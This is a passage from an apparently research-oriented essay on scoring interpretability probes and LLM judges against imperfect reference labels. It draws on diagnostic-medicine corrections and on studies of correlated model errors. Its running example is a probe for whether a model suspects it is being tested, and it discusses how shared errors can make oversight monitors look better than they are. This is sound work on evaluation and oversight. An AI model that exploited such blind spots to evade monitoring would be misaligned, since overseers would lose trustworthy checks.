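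Both explanations could apply to a probe and a judge, which might react to the same exam-like wording and might both detect an obvious suspicion more easily than a faint one. The formulas show how much the rate of shared mistakes matters, but for language models that rate has to be measured.

Subtil and colleagues represent shared errors with two covariances, *u* and *v*. If the labellers were independent, both would label a share *sS* of true positives as positive. The covariance *u* is the amount by which the actual share exceeds *sS*. Similarly, *v* is the amount by which the share of true negatives that both label as positive exceeds (1 − *c*)(1 − *C*). The full formulas add *pu* + (1 − *p*)*v* to the numerators of both apparent sensitivity and apparent specificity. Multiplied by the number of items, this quantity is a surplus, the number of extra items that both labellers label as positive.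 There is an equal surplus of items that both label as negative, because each labeller's error rates stay the same.

The error rates limit how large the surplus can be. Among the truly positive items, the probe misses 10 and the judge misses 15, so they can share at most 10 misses. In that case, both label 85 of these items positive instead of 76.5, a surplus of 8.5 (*u* = 0.085). Among the truly negative items, each has 45 false positives. If these are the same 45 items, the overlap is 45 instead of 2.25, a surplus of 42.75 (*v* = 0.0475). The maximum total surplus is therefore 51.25, reached when the probe labels positive every item that the judge does.

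| | Perfect probe | Flawed probe, independent errors | Flawed probe, greatest overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agrees with the judge's 130 positives** | 85 | 78.75 | 130 |
| **Agrees with the judge's 870 negatives** | 855 | 813.75 | 865 |
| **Apparent sensitivity** | 65.4% | 60.6% | 100% |
| **Apparent specificity** | 98.3% | 93.5% | 99.4% |

The flawed probe now scores higher than the perfect probe on both measures. The researchers could not detect the problem from their data, because a probe that agrees with the judge on 995 of 1,000 items looks excellent.

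A much smaller overlap is enough to change the ranking on some measures. Suppose the probe and the judge share errors only on items that are truly negative. If 8.5 of the probe's 45 false positives are also false positives for the judge, the probe's apparent sensitivity matches that of the perfect probe. At about 13, its apparent J also matches.

Errors can also coincide less often than they would by chance. Subtil and colleagues mention tests that detect different subgroups of patients. Similarly, a judge might catch suspicions that the subject model writes down, while a probe catches mostly unwritten ones. But two fairly accurate labellers rarely make the same error by chance, so this can lower the score only slightly. In the example, the lowest possible apparent sensitivity is 57.7%, only three points below the value for independent errors, while the highest is 39 points above it. When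 we don't know how often errors coincide, we are therefore mostly uncertain about how much the score is inflated.

### Examples from typhoid tests and satellite images

Storey, Huang and colleagues (2015), in *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, gave an example using blood culture, the usual reference for typhoid. They assumed that 20% of patients are infected and that culture detects half of all infections and never gives a false positive. They also assumed that a new test has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. If the two tests' errors are independent, scoring the new test against culture gives the correct sensitivity, 80%, because every patient with a positive culture is infected. But the measured specificity is only 82.2%, because infections that the new test detects and culture misses are counted as false positives.

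When they then assumed a correlation of 0.4 between the two tests' results among infected patients, the apparent sensitivity rose to 96%. Of 1,000 patients, 200 have typhoid, and blood culture finds 100 of them. The new test detects 96 of those 100, but only 64 of the 100 that culture misses. Its true sensitivity is still 160 out of 200, or 80%. The apparent sensitivity measures how well the new test detects the infections that culture can find, which may be easier to detect.

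Even a judge that never gave false positives could distort a probe's measured score. If the judge is told to label a transcript positive only when the evidence is overwhelming, it may have nearly perfect specificity, but its positive labels will be limited to obvious cases, where any reasonable probe should do well.

Storey and colleagues also tried a hypothetical reference test with a sensitivity and specificity of 85%. The new test's apparent sensitivity was 51.0% when the two tests' errors were independent, 66.8% when their correlation was 0.4, and 78.6% when it was 0.7. The last figure is close to the true value only because two large biases cancelled. Under the same conditions, apparent specificity was 98.3%, while the true value was 90%. A plausible score is therefore weak evidence that the reference is good.

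*Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* (Foody, 2023), a paper with examples from satellite mapping, gives an extreme case. A classifier with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.5, no better than a coin toss, is scored against a reference with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.7. The reference errs only on items that the classifier also gets wrong. The classifier's apparent Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for coin tossing and 1 for perfect agreement, reaches 0.65. At a prevalence of 10%, its apparent sensitivity would be 0.94.

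A real coin couldn't do this, because its errors would be independent of the reference. The classifier in Foody's example must be responding to something other than the target condition. For instance, a probe might respond to test-like formatting that is unrelated to whether the subject model suspects a test. If the judge partly relies on the same formatting, the probe could score well without detecting suspicion.

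### A hallucination probe that scores above the ceiling

Researchers can sometimes find signs of shared errors by working out how high a score could be without them. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect made-up names, dates and citations as a model writes them. Claude 4 Sonnet, with access to web search, labelled each entity as supported or not, and the researchers used these labels to train and test the probes.

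They also measured the judge's error rates, which few studies do, by inserting known errors into paraphrased Wikipedia passages. The judge caught 729 of the 904 errors (80.6% sensitivity) and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities (84.2% specificity). On Llama-3.3-70B, a linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.87 on long answers, and a version that also trained small additions to the model's weights reached 0.90.

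The apparent AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a random item the judge marked positive above a random item the judge marked negative. If both labels are right, the probe should usually score the first item higher. If both are wrong, it should usually score the first item lower. If only one is wrong, the two items have the same true status, and with independent errors either is equally likely to score higher. The apparent AUROC's excess over 0.5 is therefore the true excess multiplied by the same factor that shrinks Youden's J.

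With the measured error rates of Obeso and colleagues' judge, that factor is at most 0.65 at any prevalence. A perfect probe would have an apparent AUROC of at most about 0.82. The reported scores of 0.87 and 0.90 exceed this ceiling, so at least one assumption must be wrong. The judge may be more accurate on the models' own answers than on altered Wikipedia passages. Or the probes may share the judge's errors because they learned from its labels. A human annotator agreed with the judge on 84% of 50 entities, but this sample is too small to distinguish between these explanations.

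Although the probes' training covered only made-up entities, they also detected wrong answers to mathematics problems, so they evidently learned something about real errors. But some of their score on long answers may reflect how well they predict what Claude will fail to verify. For example, both the judge and a probe that had learned from it might mistake an obscure but genuine citation for a fabricated one.

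### Correcting for known error rates

If the judge's error rates are known and its errors are independent of the method's, we can calculate the method's true sensitivity and specificity exactly from expected counts. Staquet and colleagues published a correction in 1981, and Sherwin (2022) derived an equivalent one step by step in *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications*.

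The first step is to find the number of true positives, *n*, among *N* items. The judge's positive labels consist of true positives it caught and true negatives it wrongly flagged, so their number is *e* = *nS* + (*N* − *n*)(1 − *C*). Solving for *n* gives:

*n* = [*e* − *N*(1 − *C*)] / (*S* + *C* − 1)

In the example, this is (130 − 50)/0.8 = 100. Used alone, this step is the Rogan–Gladen correction for prevalence.

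Next, let *g* be the number of items that the probe marks positive and *b* the number of those that the judge marks negative. With independent errors:

*g* = *ns* + (*N* − *n*)(1 − *c*)

*b* = *ns*(1 − *S*) + (*N* − *n*)(1 − *c*)*C*

Multiplying the first equation by *C* and subtracting the second removes the probe's unknown false positives. What remains is *gC* − *b* = *ns*(*S* + *C* − 1). Dividing by *n*(*S* + *C* − 1), which equals *e* − *N*(1 − *C*), gives the corrected sensitivity:

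*s* = (*gC* − *b*) / [*e* − *N*(1 − *C*)]

The probe marks 135 items positive, and the judge marks 56.25 of these negative. The corrected sensitivity is (135 × 0.95 − 56.25)/(130 − 50) = 72/80, or 90%, which matches the probe's true sensitivity. Let *h* be the number of items the probe marks negative, and *k* the number of those the judge marks positive. The same steps give a corrected specificity of (*hS* − *k*)/(*NS* − *e*) = 684/720, or 95%.

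Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2021), in *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, used simulations to compare Staquet's correction with one they attributed to Brenner. They drew 200 random samples at sizes from 50 to 1,000, with a prevalence of 30%. The reference was better than the new test in one scenario, worse in another and equally good in a third. When the errors of the test and the reference were independent, Staquet's correction recovered the true values in all three scenarios, although the researchers recommended samples of more than 200 when the new test was better than the reference. The uncorrected sensitivity and the sensitivity from Brenner's formula were both too low by more than 0.1.

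On average, Brenner's formula did worse than no correction. Sherwin suggests that Umemneku Chikere and colleagues may have misread Brenner's equations, which calculate apparent values from true ones, as a correction. The algebra supports this. Their version of Brenner's sensitivity formula is the formula for apparent sensitivity with the observed values in place of the true ones, so it applies the distortion a second time. In the worked example, it would turn the probe's apparent sensitivity of 60.6% into 45.3%. The simulations are therefore weak evidence about Brenner's own work.

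The choice of correction formula made a large difference in a study of 261 patients with HIV, which tested whether cell samples could detect precancerous changes. The reference was a biopsy with an assumed sensitivity of 74% and specificity of 91%. The cell test's estimated sensitivity was 65% without correction, 89% with Staquet's formula and 50% with Brenner's. A doctor might rely on a negative result to rule out the condition if the test finds 89% of cases, but not if it finds only half.

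### Where the correction fails

Umemneku Chikere and colleagues found that Staquet's correction can give impossible values when the prevalence is below 10% or above 90%. In their simulations, the average corrected sensitivity was in the trillions at prevalences of 1% and 2%. This happens because the denominator, *e* − *N*(1 − *C*), can be close to zero. In the worked example with 10 true positives per 1,000 items, the judge is expected to mark 58 items positive, and the formula subtracts 50, leaving 8. Chance alone typically moves the judge's count up or down by about 7, which can easily bring the denominator near zero or make it negative.

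Staquet's correction can also produce impossible estimates on real data. In a study of two devices for detecting decay in children's teeth, about 5% of teeth had deep decay according to the reference, and the correction gave the devices sensitivities of 104% and 109%. For early decay, which the reference found in 92% of teeth, the correction gave a prevalence of 120% and lowered one device's specificity from 81% to 4%.

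Small errors in the judge's assumed specificity can affect the result as much as chance variation. If researchers believed the judge in the worked example had a specificity of 0.97 instead of 0.95, they would calculate a sensitivity of 75% for the probe, compared with 115.5% if they believed it was 0.93. Measuring a specificity of 0.95 to within two percentage points takes roughly 450 true negatives with trusted labels.

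If researchers report an impossible value, readers can at least tell that something is wrong. Sherwin's second worked example uses 110 patients and a reference with sensitivity 0.75 and specificity 0.90. Sherwin gives the new test's corrected specificity as 100%, but the correction formula gives 101.5%.

Shared errors are a more serious problem because the correction amplifies their effect. In the worked example, each surplus item adds 1/130 to the probe's apparent sensitivity but 1/80 to its corrected sensitivity. A surplus of four items raises the corrected sensitivity from 90% to 95%, and a surplus of eight raises it to 100%. With the greatest possible overlap, it reaches 154%.

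When Umemneku Chikere and colleagues gave the new test and the reference a covariance of 0.05 in both groups of patients, both correction formulas performed poorly. The new test's true sensitivity was 80%, but at a prevalence of 30%, Staquet's formula would put it at about 101%. They caution that an impossible value doesn't prove that two tests share errors, because chance can produce one even when the errors are independent. A plausible value, such as a corrected sensitivity of 95%, doesn't rule out shared errors either.

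We can't learn how much the judge's errors overlap with the probe's by testing the judge alone. Obeso and colleagues' check on altered Wikipedia passages would be more informative about this overlap if they also ran their probes on those passages.

### Comparing two methods

Researchers often care more about which method is better than about either method's exact score. A fallible judge can still rank two methods correctly if it grades both on the same items and its errors are independent of theirs. The judge then shrinks both methods' J by the same factor, so their order does not change. The same is true of AUROC. Ranking by sensitivity alone is less reliable, as in the example where the flawed probe outscored the perfect one at 1% prevalence.

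Using simulations, Menten and Lesaffre (2015), in *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, found that an imperfect reference often causes only limited bias in the difference between two tests' sensitivities or specificities. The bias was strong only when one test's errors were strongly correlated with the reference's errors and the other test's were not.

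How much the judge's errors distort a comparison between two probes depends on the judge and the prevalence. If the probe in the worked example is compared with one that has a sensitivity of 0.80 and the same specificity, the true difference in sensitivity is 10 percentage points. If the probes' errors are independent of the judge's, the measured difference is 6.5 points, because only 65.4% of the judge's positive labels are right.

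Menten and Lesaffre found more bias in comparisons that used odds ratios, even when the errors were independent. The diagnostic odds ratio is the odds of a positive result among items with the condition, divided by the odds among items without it. The true odds ratios of these two probes are 171 and 76, so the first is 2.25 times the second. When both probes are measured against the judge, the first ratio is only about 1.27 times the second.

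Their analysis of two tests for visceral leishmaniasis, a parasitic disease, shows how errors in the reference can distort the tests' scores more than the difference between them. Treating the reference as perfect gave specificities between 75% and 82% for the two tests. Allowing for errors in the reference raised them to between 90% and 94%. The estimated difference between the tests was 1.5 to 5.3 percentage points in the first set of analyses and about 3 points in the second.

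The ranking of two methods can change if one shares more errors with the judge than the other. Suppose the better method's J exceeds the worse one's by *d*. The worse method scores higher in apparent J if its surplus of shared errors exceeds the better method's by more than *N* × *p*(1 − *p*) × (*S* + *C* − 1) × *d*. For the flawed and perfect probes, *d* is 0.15 and the threshold is 10.8 items out of 1,000. If *d* were 0.05, the threshold would be 3.6 items. A few shared errors can therefore reverse a close ranking, and the threshold is even lower when the condition is rare or the judge is weak.

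In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) tested whether probes on Llama-3.3-70B could identify conversations that might lead to serious harm, and compared the probes with language models that read the text. GPT-4o supplied the reference labels and also wrote the synthetic examples used to train the probes. Some of the language models were fine-tuned on those examples too, while others were only prompted.

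When the researchers trained the probes only on synthetic data, the largest prompted models did best overall. At an apparent false positive rate of 1%, the best probe detected 43% of the high-stakes cases and the best language model detected 55%. The researchers then trained the probes further on samples from the test domains, again using GPT-4o's labels. Just 32 samples improved the probes, and with enough samples they outperformed the prompted Llama-3.3-70B.

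This may well be a real improvement, since the probes had never seen text from those domains. But it is also the situation Menten and Lesaffre warn about, because the probes learned from the judge's labels and the prompted model did not. If GPT-4o tends to rate angry but harmless messages as high-stakes, a probe can learn to do the same and score higher as a result. The comparison with fine-tuned language models is less prone to this bias when both they and the probes learned from GPT-4o's data.

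McKenzie and colleagues checked some of GPT-4o's labels by hand and found high agreement. They also dropped conversations that GPT-4o rated as ambiguous or labelled with low confidence. This filtering probably removed many of GPT-4o's labelling errors, but it also made the test easier than real use.

They then balanced each dataset so that half the remaining labels were positive. Such balancing doesn't undo the effect of low prevalence, because apparent sensitivity depends only on the items the judge marked positive, and discarding negative labels at random doesn't change the share of positive labels that are wrong.

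A perfect probe can also fail a strict limit on false positives. In the worked example, 15 of the 870 items the judge labels negative are really positive. The perfect probe flags all 15, so its apparent false positive rate is 1.7%, which would exceed a 1% limit.

Comparing two methods requires fewer trusted labels than measuring either one, because researchers need them only for the items on which the methods disagree. Where the methods agree, they are both right or both wrong, so the item can't affect which has the higher accuracy, sensitivity or specificity. The flawed and perfect probes disagree on 55 of the 1,000 transcripts. If the judge's errors overlap as much as possible with the flawed probe's, the judge's labels match the flawed probe's on all 55, but a careful reviewer with a reliable way to establish the truth would find that the perfect probe was right every time.

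## How often language models make the same mistakes

A convenient measure of shared errors is the correlation between two labellers' mistakes among items with the same true status. It is 0 if the errors are independent. In the example with 1,000 transcripts, a correlation of about 0.2 is enough for the flawed probe to match the perfect probe's apparent J. Average error correlations measured across many pairs of language models are mostly above 0.2. But these measurements come mainly from multiple-choice exams and similar tasks, so applying them to a probe and a judge needs justification.

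### Agreement on wrong answers

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. They used the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 questions on HELM, a Stanford leaderboard, and of 349 models to about 12,000 questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard. Each HELM question has three wrong options, so two models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. On average, pairs of models agreed 60% of the time. Most of the Hugging Face questions have ten options, which puts chance agreement at 12.7%, but pairs agreed 42.3% of the time on average.

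Shared origins explain some of the agreement. When a Llama model that handles images and the text-only Llama model it derives from were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. But a model from Google and one from the company Writer did so more than 99% of the time, and the researchers knew of no published connection between them.

A regression roughly estimated what makes two models agree on wrong answers. On HELM, models from the same developer agreed 2.2 percentage points more often. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more often than an average pair. On the Hugging Face questions, the same difference in accuracy added about 5 points, compared with 6.6 for a shared developer and 7.6 for a shared architecture. Errors in the answer key may explain part of the accuracy effect, because when the key is wrong,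 two models that both give the correct answer are counted as sharing a mistake.

Kim and colleagues also used individual models as judges, treating each judge's own answers as correct. This method overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge, especially those from the same developer, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports an even higher rate of agreement on a more specialised exam, where the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. These percentages are relevant to an oracle that has many possible wrong answers, but not to a probe that answers yes or no, because a probe and a judge that are both wrong must give the same answer. For a probe, the relevant measure is how often both are wrong.

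### CAPA: agreement beyond what accuracy explains

Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are usually right. If two models are each 90% accurate and their errors are independent, they agree on at least 81% of questions. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposed a measure called chance adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), which subtracts the agreement that accuracy alone would produce.

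A model answering a multiple-choice question gives each option a probability. CAPA multiplies the two models' probabilities for each option, then adds up the products. The sum is the chance that the models would agree if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. The average of this sum over all questions is the observed agreement, *A*.

The next step is to work out the agreement expected from independent models. Let *a*₁ and *a*₂ be the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option, and suppose each question has *w* wrong options. An independent model, by definition, spreads its remaining probability evenly over the wrong options. The expected agreement is then:

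*E* = *a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂)/*w*

CAPA = (*A* − *E*)/(1 − *E*)

Suppose two models each give the correct option an average probability of 0.8 on questions with three wrong options. Their expected agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 0.653. If their observed agreement is 0.80, CAPA is (0.80 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. A value of 0 means the models agree no more than expected from their accuracy, and 1 is the maximum.

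CAPA also works for yes-or-no labels if you treat each label as certain. For the flawed probe and the judge in the worked example, it is about 0.01 when their errors are independent and 0.95 when their errors overlap as much as possible. But CAPA assumes that an independent model is equally likely to fail on every question, so questions that are hard for both models raise its value.

Goel and colleagues used CAPA to test whether judges favour models that resemble them. Nine judges graded 39 models' free-text answers to exam questions without an answer key. The models also answered the questions in multiple-choice form, which gave their true accuracy and similarity to each judge. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama scored 51% on the multiple-choice version and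 Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%.

The correlation between a judge's scores and CAPA averaged 0.84. Some of this correlation reflects model quality, since models that resemble a good judge tend to be good themselves. When the researchers held accuracy constant, correlations between 0.35 and 0.65 remained, generally larger for the smaller judges. The researchers acknowledge that this does not establish that similarity causes the higher scores. To show causation, they would need a way to make a model less similar to the judge without making it worse.

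They also found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with others in its band from different developers. CAPA was higher in the more accurate bands. It was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty probably explains little of the trend. All of these models date from early 2025 or before, so the study doesn't measure any convergence since then.

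### Nine judges worth about two votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how much is gained by combining nine language-model judges from seven developers. The judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli counted their most common answer as correct. Each judge was wrong on 28% to 36% of the pairs. The correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.391 across the 36 possible pairs of judges.

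A formula from survey statistics, due to Leslie Kish, converts this average into a number of independent votes. For *k* judges with an average error correlation of *r*:

Effective votes = *k*/[1 + (*k* − 1)*r*]

Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent judges. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could never raise this number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

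All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such item. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, barely more often than the best single judge (71.8%). Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. The result was similar on a task where judges choose the better of two answers (1.99 effective votes). Asking the judges to reason before answering made their errors more correlated.

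People often disagree about these sentences, and if all nine judges choose a defensible minority reading, the study counts it as a shared mistake. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes, which implies an average correlation of about 0.30. Ambiguity therefore explains only part of the overlap.

### Choosing a judge from another developer

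Researchers often choose a judge from a different developer, hoping it will make different errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested this with 15 open models from five families. They had the models assess whether claims were true, and trained two types of linear probe to read a verdict from each model's activations. The mass-mean probe uses a difference of averages, as Nguyen and colleagues' probe did, and the other type uses logistic regression.

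| | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| **Error correlation, Kohli's judges** | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| **Error correlation, mass-mean probes** | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| **Error correlation, logistic probes** | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| **False claims that both mass-mean probes accept** | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| **False claims that both logistic probes accept** | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Using probes from different families lowers the correlation somewhat but hardly changes how often two probes accept the same false claim. About half of those shared acceptances would occur even if errors were independent, because each probe is often wrong. Rates varied far more between individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%, than between the two groups. Among Kohli's judges, the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Coming from different families is therefore weak evidence that two judges' errors are independent,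 and it is better to measure how often that pair makes the same mistakes.

### When the judge does not know the answer

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, studied when a language model's grades can replace an expert's. Six models each answered 200 questions, 160 of them written by finance professionals, and experts graded all 1,200 answers. Five of the models then served as judges. Because each judge had also answered the questions, the researchers could separate its grades on questions it had answered correctly from its grades on those it had got wrong.

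Cohen's kappa measures agreement, with 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. When GPT-4o had to choose between a right and a wrong answer, its kappa with the experts was 0.78 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.30 on the others. When it graded single answers, the values were 0.46 and 0.16. The gap was smaller for some judges, such as Yi 1.5 34B, whose values for single answers were 0.23 and 0.18.

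When the researchers gave GPT-4o an expert's answer to compare against, its kappa on the questions it had failed rose from 0.30 to 0.83, so its poor marking was mostly due to lacking the right answer rather than to those questions being harder to mark. When it used its own wrong answer as the guide, kappa fell to 0.16. A judge that relies on its own wrong answer is likely to pass other answers that make the same mistake.

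Interpretability researchers who plant a secret word can give the judge that word, which is like giving it the expert's answer. A judge deciding whether a model privately suspected it was being tested has no such answer and can't work one out from the text alone. That judge is closer to the position of GPT-4o on the questions GPT-4o had failed, although finance questions are a distant analogy.

### Shared errors, self-preference and hard questions

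A judge may score a method too highly because both make the same mistakes, or because the judge favours text in its own style. Mistakes can also coincide just because some items are hard for every model. Papers often group these causes under "correlated judges", but they have different remedies.

**Self-preference** is a judge's tendency to overrate its own output. A judge may prefer its own answers because they are better, so researchers compare the preference with a baseline. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) subtracts the rate at which the judge's answers really are better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) subtracts the preference of a more trustworthy judge. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares the rank a model gives its own answer with the rank other judges give it.

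Language models used as judges can favour their own answers and those of related models, but the bias varies. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own answers, while Llama 3 8B underrated its own. GPT and Claude judges also gave higher scores to other models in their families. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found that judges were modestly lenient towards their own families after adjusting for each judge's strictness and each model's performance. In *K-Bench* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol ranked GPT-5.6 Luna, a model from its own family, second of nine, while two other judges ranked it fourth. The study couldn't determine whether Sol recognised a familiar style or disagreed with the other judges about quality.

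The formulas for shared errors do not cover self-preference, because they describe a method and a judge that label the same items separately. A judge that never sees a probe's output can't favour it. Self-preference matters when a judge grades an oracle's written answers, where it appears as a higher false positive rate for some oracles than for others. Krumdick and colleagues found that judges passed more of the wrong answers that they had written themselves. Suppose two oracles are each right 40% of the time, and a judge passes 90% of the right answers from both. If it passes 10% of the first oracle's wrong answers and 25% of the second's, the oracles score 42% and 51%. Correcting the scores requires the judge's error rates for each oracle.

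*CoEval* (2026) drops any judge that shares a developer with the model it would grade. This prevents a judge from favouring models from its own family, but it would leave most of the error correlation in the table above.

**Hard questions**, like mild cases in medicine, lead labellers to make the same mistakes even when they have nothing else in common. Suppose 10% of the true negatives are hard, and a probe and a judge each mislabel half of those, independently of each other, and none of the rest. Each then has a false positive rate of 5%. If their errors were independent across all the true negatives, both would be wrong on 0.25% of them. Instead, both are wrong on 2.5%, and the correlation between their errors is 0.47.

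The formulas cover this kind of overlap, because the covariances *u* and *v* reflect errors that coincide for any reason. Researchers need only the size of the overlap to correct a score, but they also need to know its cause to choose a better judge. If the items are hard for every model, a new judge will probably fail on the same ones.

Wrong answers to multiple-choice questions can sometimes show whether a question was just hard or the models share a misconception. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 exam questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. If the models had guessed randomly among the wrong options, about 23% of them would have chosen the most popular one. The actual share was spread roughly evenly between 23% and 100% across questions, so the models' answers were evidently scattered on some questions and nearly all the same on others.

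Kohli used human disagreement as a measure of difficulty and simulated judges that were independent among items with similar levels of disagreement. Difficulty measured this way accounted for only 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy that independent judges would achieve, or 13.5% when the items were grouped more finely. These figures are probably underestimates, because the sentences people disagree about are not necessarily the ones that mislead language models.

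### How overlap could arise in interpretability

Shared mistakes could arise when a language model explains a sparse autoencoder's features and then scores its own explanations. If an explanation is vague, a scorer from the same family may fill in the gaps as the explainer would have, so the explanation will seem clearer than it would to other readers. This is plausible, but measuring it requires varying both models. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied only the explainer in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, comparing Gemini Flash with GPT-4o-mini and keeping Gemini Flash as the scorer.

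One study measured how consistent each feature's score was across explainers, using an index where 1 means all the variation comes from stable differences between features. On the subject model Apertus-8B, the index was 0.85 for detection scoring but only 0.13 for fuzzing, so the choice of explainer can matter a good deal. But switching from Gemini Flash to GPT-4o-mini changes both the quality of the explanations and how well they match the scorer, so the design can't isolate any effect of model family.

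To isolate the benefit of a match, both models would have to explain and score the same features. The benefit is the average score when each model scores its own explanations minus the average when each scores the other's. A similar design could test whether judges score claims about subject models from their own family more leniently. Van der Ben and colleagues could not test that either, because neither of their subject models came from the scorer's family.

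An oracle that began as a copy of the subject model may also share its mistakes. When the two related Llama models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 97% of the time. But this does not show how often related models fail on the same questions, or whether the similarity survives fine-tuning to read activations. The relationship is a problem if the reference labels also come from the same model family. Suppose Claude models tend to classify any implausible story as a test. An oracle built from Claude might report a suspicion that the subject model never had, and a Claude judge might mark the report correct. A planted label would expose the error, but asking the subject model would not help, since its account could contain the same mistake.

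Probes trained on a judge's labels, like those of Obeso and colleagues and McKenzie and colleagues, can learn the judge's errors most directly. Goel and colleagues provide indirect evidence from language models. They trained larger models on labels from smaller, less capable ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. They then looked at test items that the smaller model got wrong but a copy of the larger model trained on correct labels got right. The larger model trained on the smaller model's labels got 72% of these right.

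The student does not reproduce most of its teacher's mistakes, but it still gets more than a quarter of these items wrong. Some of those errors would have happened anyway, because two training runs never give identical results. A linear probe is much simpler than a language model, so it probably can't learn a judge's idiosyncratic errors one by one, but it could more easily learn a systematic error. Researchers could measure this by training one probe on the judge's labels and another on trusted labels, then comparing how often each shares the judge's errors on new items.

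### Do probes make different mistakes from judges?

Evidence about language models' answers may not apply to probes, because a judge reads text and a probe reads activations, so they might fail on different claims. Gorbett and colleagues tested a version of this argument by comparing pairs of probes with pairs of ordinary model answers on the same claims. The models were more inclined to answer "yes" than the probes were, so the researchers adjusted the thresholds until both accepted the same share of claims.

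Pairs of models then accepted 13.3% of false claims together, compared with 9.1% for pairs of mass-mean probes. Nearly all of the improvement came from the probes making fewer errors. The share expected from independent errors fell from 9.3% to 5.4%, while the extra share due to correlation fell only from 4.0% to 3.7%. The error correlation was 0.25 for the models' answers and 0.28 for the mass-mean probes, a difference well within the uncertainty. For logistic probes, the correlation was clearly higher than for the matched answers, by 0.12.

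Part of the correlation between logistic probes came from training them on the same items. The correlation fell by 0.043 when the researchers trained each probe on a separate half of the data, while the mass-mean result did not change. The training labels were correct in both cases, so this comparison does not measure what happens when two labellers learn from the same wrong labels.

These results undermine the idea that activations are in general a source of independent errors. But the study compared probes with probes and answers with answers, so it doesn't establish whether a probe's errors are independent of a judge's. One of its side results supports the objection by showing that a probe can be right when the model it reads is confidently wrong. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions, the models were wrong on 39% of the claims they were most confident about. Mass-mean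 probes separated true from false among those claims better than the models' own confidence did, with a median AUROC advantage of 0.18. On each of the other four datasets, the median advantage was about 0.05 or less.

How far the objection holds probably depends on what the label describes. A subject model computes its activations from the same text that the judge reads, so exam-like wording that misleads the judge can also mislead the probe. If the label describes something that can be inferred from the text, such as whether a conversation is high-stakes, there is little reason to expect the judge and the probe to make independent errors. A planted secret word is different, because the activations may contain information that the text does not. A model's suspicion that it is being tested could fit either case, because it may come from obvious cues in the prompt or from associations that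 no reader would notice.

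## Reference labels influenced by the method under test

Sometimes the output of the probe being evaluated helps decide which labels count as true. Medical researchers call this incorporation bias, because the reference standard incorporates the result of the test it is supposed to check. It is a separate problem from judge errors that have nothing to do with the probe. In the extreme case, if a study defined infection as a positive result on the new test, that test would have perfect sensitivity and specificity. Real cases are usually less obvious. For example, researchers might use the new test's results only to choose which labels to recheck.

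### The chlamydia dispute

Chlamydia is a sexually transmitted bacterial infection. The usual reference test was culture, which almost never gives a false positive but misses some infections. Newer tests that copy the bacterium's DNA, such as PCR, found infections that culture had missed. When these tests were scored against culture, each of those infections counted as a false positive.

Researchers responded by running a third test, called the resolver, on the samples where culture and the new test disagreed. If the resolver contradicted culture, they changed the label. This is called discrepant resolution or discrepant analysis. Alonzo and Pepe (1998), in *Assessing the Accuracy of a New Diagnostic Test*, trace it to at least 1984 and list studies that applied it to infections including tuberculosis, hepatitis C and herpes. According to the US CDC's 2002 guidance, *Screening Tests To Detect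 Chlamydia trachomatis and Neisseria gonorrhoeae Infections*, most evaluators of chlamydia and gonorrhoea tests had used it.

Alonzo and Pepe illustrate the procedure with a study of 324 patients at clinics in China and Taiwan. The new test was an immunoassay, which detects molecules from the bacterium, and the resolver was PCR.

| | Culture positive | Culture negative |
|---|---|---|
| **Immunoassay positive** | 20 | 7 |
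| **Immunoassay negative** | 3 | 294 |

Against culture alone, the immunoassay had a sensitivity of 20 out of 23 (87.0%). PCR was positive for four of the seven samples that only the immunoassay had flagged, and negative for one of the three that only culture had flagged. Changing those five labels raised sensitivity to 24 out of 26 (92.3%) and specificity from 97.7% to 99.0%.

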